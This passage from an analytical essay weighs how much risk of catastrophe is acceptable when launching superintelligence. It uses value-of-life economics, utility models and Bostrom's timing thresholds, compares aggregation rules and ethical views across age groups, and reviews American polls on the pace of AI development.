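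The gap between those two Swiss figures explains why some reports value better health much lower. The World Economic Forum's *Low-tech Longevity Investments Could Unlock $6 Trillion by 2040* (2026) counts $5.8 trillion in health care savings and $645 billion in extra output from measures such as hearing aids and safer homes. *The longevity dividend*, a 2026 commentary, cites a loss of about £150 billion a year from long-term illness among working-age people in the United Kingdom. Such sums are useful to a finance ministry, but they leave out what people would pay just to be alive, so they count a retired person's sudden death as a saving.

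### Why a 50% risk is different

The value of a statistical life is based on how much money people want for taking small risks of death, and it does not apply to large risks. If a worker wants $500 to take a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, the implied value is $5 million, but the worker has not offered to die for that amount.

Someone with 40 years left who consumes $40,000 a year will consume $1.6 million in total. Under Jones's utility function with γ at 2, a year at consumption c has a utility of 7 − 1/c, where today's consumption equals 1. A year at today's consumption therefore has a utility of 6, which makes it worth six times annual consumption. With no discounting, the value of a statistical life is 40 × 6 × $40,000, or $9.6 million.

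To accept a risk p of immediate death, she needs enough extra consumption to raise the value of each year from 6 to 6 / (1 − p), since she enjoys it only if she survives. To remove a risk that she already faces, she would give up consumption until the value of each year fell to 6 × (1 − p). If she can spread the payments evenly over the 40 years, the totals are:

| Risk of death | $9.6 million × risk | Most she would pay to remove it | Least she would accept to run it |
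|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $960 | $959 | $961 |
| 1% | $96,000 | $90,600 | $103,200 |
| 10% | $960,000 | $600,000 | $3.2 million |
| 50% | $4.8 million | $1.2 million | No sum is enough |

At a 0.01% risk of death, the three methods give answers within a couple of dollars of each other. At 1%, simple multiplication is still fairly accurate. At 50%, it gives four times what she would pay to escape the risk, because it ignores that she can't pay more than she has. Even to escape certain death, she would pay at most $1.37 million, which would leave her with just enough to make life worth living.

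In Jones's model, no payment could persuade her to run the 50% risk. The payment would have to make each surviving year worth 12, but a year can be worth at most 7. By the same reasoning, she should refuse any payment to run a risk above one in seven.

That limit depends on the shape of the utility function. With logarithmic utility, which has no ceiling, she would accept the 50% risk if her consumption rose about 400-fold, to $16 million a year. She would want $960 for the 0.01% risk, instead of $961. No wage study could detect a one-dollar difference, so even with perfect data on small risks, we could not say whether any amount of money would make a 50% risk acceptable.

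The arithmetic also leaves out some differences between a risk to everyone and a risk at work. Workers choose their jobs, and those who mind danger least tend to take the dangerous jobs. A miner who dies may leave his savings to his children, but nobody would be left to inherit anything after extinction. A mining company can pay its miners from what its customers spend, but nobody outside humanity could pay people to accept a risk of extinction. If everyone were like the woman in the example, a 10% risk would require tripling everyone's consumption, and the money could come only from what superintelligence produced after a successful launch.

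She might still accept the 50% risk for the chance of another 1,400 years, because it is only money that can't compensate her.

### From decades to centuries

Valuing that longer life in dollars changes the acceptable risk only if the value of a year changes as life gets longer. At a constant $250,000 a year, 1,400 years are worth $350 million and 40 years are worth $10 million, so the acceptable risk is 1 − 10/350, or 97%. This isn't independent support for Bostrom's figure, because the $250,000 cancels out and leaves the same calculation, 40 divided by 1,400.

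In Scott and colleagues' table, each extra year from slower ageing is worth about 2% less to a 40-year-old than the one before. If that decline continued indefinitely, even an endless life would add only about $17 million to the roughly $11.5 million that her expected life is already worth, and she would accept a risk of up to about 60% to get it. This is only a rough guide, since it extends a 30-year trend indefinitely and treats dollars as a steady measure of well-being.

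Most of that decline comes from discounting. In these models, people can save and borrow, so future years of life are discounted at the interest rate. At 2%, a year of life valued at $250,000 that begins a thousand years from now is worth less than a tenth of a cent today.

But a year of life also becomes worth more money as people get richer. Hall and Jones assume a 6% return on savings and consumption growth of about 2% a year. With γ at 2, the value of a year of life then rises by about 4% a year, which offsets most of the 6%. The remaining discount, about 1.7% a year, reflects people's impatience. At that rate, a year of life a century from now is worth 18% as much as a year now, compared with only 0.3% at 6%. Discounting at the full market rate while holding the value of a year fixed therefore makes a long life look far less valuable than it is in the model.

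Someone also has to pay for the extra years. If the woman's $1.6 million had to last 1,400 years, with no further earnings and no interest, she would have about $1,100 a year. In Jones's model, life on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than death. She would do best to live only 140 years, spending $11,400 a year. That life would be worth only about twice her present one, so her acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 51%.

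This is too pessimistic if the extra years are healthy, because she could go on working. Hall and Jones assume that people of every age produce the same amount, so people can support themselves through a longer life. Murphy and Topel's assumption is closer to present practice, with a retirement income of half of earnings from the age of 65. That would be unsustainable if people retired at 65 and lived for another thousand years. Retirement ages can change, though, and the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Longevity Literacy* cites figures that attribute 90% of the recent growth in Europe's workforce to people over 50. Some of that growth must reflect an ageing population, and people's willingness to work a few years past 65 is weak evidence that they would work for centuries.

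Savings could replace some of the work. A fund of $2 million that earned 2% a year above inflation would pay $40,000 a year forever. If superintelligence did most jobs better than people, many people would have to live on such funds or on government payments, and their consumption would depend on who owned the machines. Murphy and Topel's method values an hour of free time at the wage a person could have earned, so if machines drove wages to zero, it would count centuries of leisure as worthless, however much people enjoyed them.

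## Choosing one risk level for people who differ

Whoever decides when to launch the AI has to pick one date and one level of risk for everybody, even if they know exactly what each person would choose. The launch can't carry a 1% risk for a student and a 30% risk for her great-grandmother.

People's interests conflict over how long to wait before launching AI. Their differences hardly matter if the only options are launching now and never launching. If a successful launch would give people 1,400 years of life and every year counts equally, people of all ages could accept a risk of catastrophe above 95%.

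### Three people and four rules

A hypothetical world has three people, aged 25, 50 and 80. Their chances of dying within a year are 0.1%, 0.4% and 4.6%, roughly those of Americans their age. Safety work cuts the probability of catastrophe by 10% of its level each year. The formula for a person's own launch threshold gives the highest risk each should accept for a launch today, which is 0.3% for the 25-year-old, 3% for the 50-year-old and 30.5% for the 80-year-old.

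If the risk is now 20%, the 80-year-old wants to launch at once. The 50-year-old would wait about 10 years and the 25-year-old about 21, by which time their own limits will have risen with age. Four simple ways of settling the matter give four different answers:

| Rule | Highest risk for a launch today | Wait if the risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| The most cautious person has a veto | 0.3% | 21 years |
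| Follow the median person | 3% | 10 years |
| Average the three limits | 11.3% | 3 years |
| Maximise total years of life | 13.6% | 2 years |

The last rule uses the group's average hazard in the timing formula, because people of any age lose 1,400 years if they die while waiting. The 80-year-old accounts for nine-tenths of that average, so the result depends almost entirely on her interests.

Under the median rule, by contrast, the 25-year-old and the 50-year-old outvote the 80-year-old, because each vote counts equally however much the voter stands to lose. Compared with a launch in 2 years, waiting 10 years gives the 25-year-old about 115 more years of life on average and the 50-year-old about 65. The 80-year-old loses nearly 500, since she will probably die before the launch.

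If we compromise by averaging, the result depends on what we average. The three people's preferred waits average about 10 years, but averaging the risks they would accept leads to a launch after 3 years.

The 80-year-old would almost certainly die during a 21-year wait, so giving the most cautious people a veto is not safe for her. If she could also veto any plan likely to kill her, the group would have no plan left.

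### Eight billion people

The United Nations' 2024 estimates put the world's median age at a little over 30. About a quarter of people are under 15, and about a tenth are 65 or older.

With 10% safety progress, maximising total years of life means accepting a risk of up to about 6%, based on the world's actual death rate. The median person is in their early thirties and, at American death rates, should accept less than 1%. A rough calculation puts the average of everyone's limits near 5%. Healthy children have the lowest limit, zero, because their chance of dying this year is already lower than it would be after a launch.

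If the risk starts at 20%, maximising total years means waiting about 10 years before launch, during which some 600 million of the people now alive would die. Following the median person means waiting almost twice as long, and more than a billion would die before launch. The longer wait would lower the risk at launch from about 7% to about 3%.

Leaving out children under 15, who can't vote, raises the median age only to about 40, and a 40-year-old American's limit is still just 1.4%.

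Häggström wants the consent of a "solid majority". He rejects giving everyone a veto because that would amount to a blanket prohibition, which even he might find excessive. If a solid majority meant two-thirds of adults, and all adults voted purely for their own survival, the deciding voter would be in their early thirties. This rule would fall well short of a ban but would still delay a launch by nearly two decades in this example.

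### The prioritarian argument for hurrying

All four rules leave out how well off people already are. Prioritarianism gives extra weight to the worse off, and Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose if it goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. The old and the sick also have less time to wait for better odds. In the three-person example, counting the 80-year-old's years double raises the threshold from 13.6% to 18.5%.

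Giving priority to the worse off is a separate reason from the declining value of extra years. Bostrom illustrates the difference with the choice of whom to give a hundred-dollar bill. A poor person would usually benefit more from it than a rich one. But even if a rich man without cash needed a taxi home and would benefit just as much, a prioritarian would still rather give it to the poor person.

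Poverty complicates the argument, because poor countries have young populations, and young people have more reason to wait. Bostrom replies that people in poor countries still have fewer years left on average. That gap is much smaller than the gap in life expectancy at birth, which can be more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries.

A person's reason to hurry, however, depends mainly on their chance of dying soon, not on how many years they have left. At any given age, a poor person is more likely to die than a rich one, so poor individuals may well have reason to hurry. But low-income countries have so many young people that their overall death rate is slightly lower than that of rich countries, so it is doubtful that these countries as a whole have less time to wait. They would have even less reason to hurry if the new treatments reached them years after everyone else.

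### Who counts as worse off?

The argument also depends on how age affects whether a person counts as badly off. Bostrom considers several possibilities.

We might judge how well off people are by how many years they have left. The old are then worse off, since they are closer to illness and death. Giving them priority favors launching AI sooner.

Giving the young more weight because they have lived fewer years has the opposite effect. If the 25-year-old's interests count double, the threshold in the example falls from 13.6% to 10.6%. Bostrom thinks this weighting is a mistake. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic condition that will kill them both at 30, and a single dose of a therapy that would let one of them live to 50. It seems implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim to it just because he has lived for less time. Their claims seem equal, or perhaps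 the 20-year-old's is stronger.

Bostrom finds it more plausible to count total lifespan, which treats those two patients alike. The question is then who would have the shortest life without superintelligence. Old people have already survived the dangers that kill some people young, but young people can expect decades of medical progress. If life expectancy in rich countries keeps rising at recent rates, he suggests, people now around 80 may have the shortest total lives, so this measure would also favour an earlier launch. He leaves the answer open for poor countries, where many children die in infancy.

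Even for rich countries, his answer depends on a forecast of medical progress. At current American death rates, an 80-year-old can expect to reach 89, and a 20-year-old only about 80. Medical progress would have to add nearly ten years to the 20-year-old's life before the 80-year-old counted as worse off. That could happen, but Olshansky and colleagues found that gains in life expectancy have slowed since 1990.

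A medical breakthrough would make a larger difference. If ordinary medicine were going to defeat ageing in 30 years, people who would die before then would be far worse off than those who would live to benefit. Bostrom points out that giving priority to the worse-off group would favour an earlier launch. But the breakthrough would also give everyone else a strong reason to wait, so the overall effect could go either way.

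A more basic difficulty is that Bostrom judges who is worse off by how people's lives would go without superintelligence, while a prioritarian could judge by how their lives actually turn out. If a launch kills everyone, the worst-off people are the small children, who get only a few years of life. If it succeeds, most of the benefit goes to people who already have centuries of life. Suppose, for illustration, that we value each person's total lifespan by its logarithm, which gives much more weight to short lives. The threshold in the three-person example then falls from 13.6% to about 12%. This small change favours caution, so prioritarianism alone doesn't settle whether to hurry.

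### Fair innings

The "fair innings" view in medical ethics, for which Bostrom cites the philosopher John Harris and the health economist Alan Williams, more clearly favours the young. On this view, someone who dies before reaching a normal lifespan has missed out on a fair share of life, so people who haven't yet had that share should come first when health care is scarce. A launch that went wrong would take most of that share from a 25-year-old, whereas an 80-year-old has already had hers.

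Bostrom's two patients are no objection to this view, since both would die at 30 and miss the same number of years. The view doesn't simply favour youth, because a poor man of 50 who is likely to die at 60 also has a strong claim.

The weight given to older people's years can have a large effect on the launch date. In the three-person example, the threshold falls from 13.6% to 9.2% if the 80-year-old's years count for half as much, and to 1.7% if they don't count at all. For the whole world, ignoring everyone over 70 would cut the threshold from about 6% to about 3%, because roughly half of all deaths occur after that age.

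Few people would ignore the old completely. The usual idea of a fair innings is also hard to apply to this choice, because a fair innings would presumably grow with the normal lifespan. A woman who died at 80, a year before a successful launch, would then have missed nearly as much of a normal life as a child who died the same day. Someone who judges fairness by lifespans after the launch therefore has little reason to put the young first.

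The view was also meant for a different kind of decision, such as whether to give a hospital's only donor heart to the younger patient. A government can't reserve superintelligence for the young. It can only delay the launch for everybody, which makes young people safer while old people die waiting.

### Whose attitude to risk?

People of the same age and health can disagree about how much risk to take. If the choice were between AI now and never, three people with 40 years left could accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 97%, 93% and 13.5%, depending only on how they value later years. A planner choosing for all three can't simply average their attitudes.

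Suppose one person has a curvature parameter γ of zero and another has a γ of 0.8. Their acceptable risks are 97% and 51%, which average 74%. If we instead average their γs, we get 0.4, and the acceptable risk is 88%.

To add up their utilities, we first have to put them on a common scale, and we can't determine from their choices which scale is right. The acceptable risk for the pair is 95% if an ordinary 40-year life counts as one unit for each person, but 74% if the 1,400-year life does.

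One alternative is to follow the most cautious people whose attitude to risk is still reasonable. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a rule like this for choices on behalf of people whose attitudes we don't know. Its main appeal is that we shouldn't expose anyone to a gamble they could reasonably refuse. A doctor treating an unconscious stranger, for example, wouldn't assume that the patient liked taking risks. The difficulty is deciding who is reasonable. Someone with a γ of 1 would refuse any risk of immediate death, so excluding that person as unreasonable could raise the acceptable risk from zero to a substantial level.

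Using the typical member's limit instead prevents a few extreme people from deciding for everyone and gives the group roughly what most of its members want. But it could impose a 93% risk on someone whose limit is 13.5%, and that is hard to justify to her merely because other people would accept it.

A neutral rule would ignore people's attitudes and count every expected year of life equally. This treats people alike and doesn't rely on surveys in which many answers are confused. But it suits a health service, which makes thousands of separate decisions, better than a single AI launch that might kill everyone. People's views about their own lives surely deserve some weight too.

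The cautious rule seems best for choosing between a launch and a tolerable life without one, where the person who refuses the gamble keeps something she values. It is less helpful for choosing a launch date, because people also die during a delay. Age affects the best date more than attitudes to risk do, so disagreements due to age are harder to resolve. With a 20% starting risk and 10% safety progress, raising γ from 0.26 to 0.8 adds about five years to the best wait in Bostrom's model, while the best waits for a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old differ by 23 years.

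### How fast people want AI to develop

We could ask people directly what chance of extinction they would accept, but pollsters rarely do. Kruger has put a similar question to visitors to a website. They are asked to imagine that experts can build a superintelligence with a 90% chance of curing all diseases, letting people live as long as they want and making everyone enormously rich, and a 10% chance of killing everyone. The experts will build it only if most people vote yes. The question is good, but people who choose to visit such a site are unlikely to represent the public.

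Representative polls usually ask about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, and 8% too slowly. A survey seven months earlier, reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), asked 5,119 adults whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, and 63% chose too quickly and 2% too slowly. In a May poll for The Economist by YouGov (2026), 71% chose too quickly and 2% too slowly.

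Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. It also found that 86% would make companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

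Groups that campaign on AI risk report similar views. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of American adults support an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, reported by Common Dreams, over two-thirds agreed with a proposal in Congress to pause advanced AI until there are safeguards and to ban superintelligence.

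Some polls gave respondents a reason to prefer speed, but not the reason in this debate, which is to get AI's benefits sooner. In a Fox News poll described by Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. People might answer differently if the reason for speed were a cure for ageing.

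### Do the old want AI sooner?

If people thought only about their own survival, old people should generally be keener on fast AI development than young people. Several surveys allow a rough comparison of age groups. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) covers an Axios Harris poll of 2,123 adults on whether companies should "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time". Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives results from two surveys of about 1,300 adults each that included questions about AI's effects over the next ten years.

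| View of AI | Youngest adults | Oldest group |
|---|---|---|
| It is moving too fast (YouGov) | 64% (under 30) | 79% (65 and over) |
| Companies should go slowly (AURN News) | 74% (Generation Z) | 91% (Baby Boomers) |
| It will be bad for society (Gottfried and colleagues) | 48% (under 30) | 37% (50 and over) |
| It will be bad for the United States (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 47% (under 30) | 30% (65 and over) |
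| It will be good for medical research (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 43% (under 30) | 63% (65 and over) |

Contrary to what the models predict, older Americans were more likely than younger ones to want AI to slow down in the first two polls, even though they expect more good from it, especially in medicine. Similarly, in a second poll by YouGov (2026), at the end of May, 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults.

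The AP-NORC poll fits the prediction better. People under 30 were more concerned than people 60 or older, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). So the surveys conflict on which age group is more worried about speed.

The general wish for a slower pace is easier to reconcile with the models. If superintelligence were about to arrive with a 20% risk of catastrophe, and safety work could cut that risk by a tenth each year, the average American at any age under about 74 should want to wait. Most people would then be right, out of self-interest alone, to call the pace too fast. The models don't fit the finding that 79% of people 65 and over agree, because the oldest of them should not want to wait.

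But people who say AI is moving too fast may not be thinking about survival. In the May poll, YouGov also found that 60% of adults under 30 were somewhat or very worried about AI replacing jobs they and their families rely on. Older people may be thinking of their grandchildren, or may dislike rapid change. Someone who expects AI to help medical researchers may not expect to live another thousand years.

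A pollster could test the models more directly by asking people to choose between two AI launches, one in 5 years with a 20% risk of killing everyone and one in 15 years with a 7% risk. Either launch, if it succeeded, would restore everyone still alive to youthful health. At American death rates, people who cared only about how long they lived should choose the later launch until their late fifties and the earlier one after that. If older people still chose the later launch, they would be giving up years of their own life expectancy, and the pollster could ask them why.
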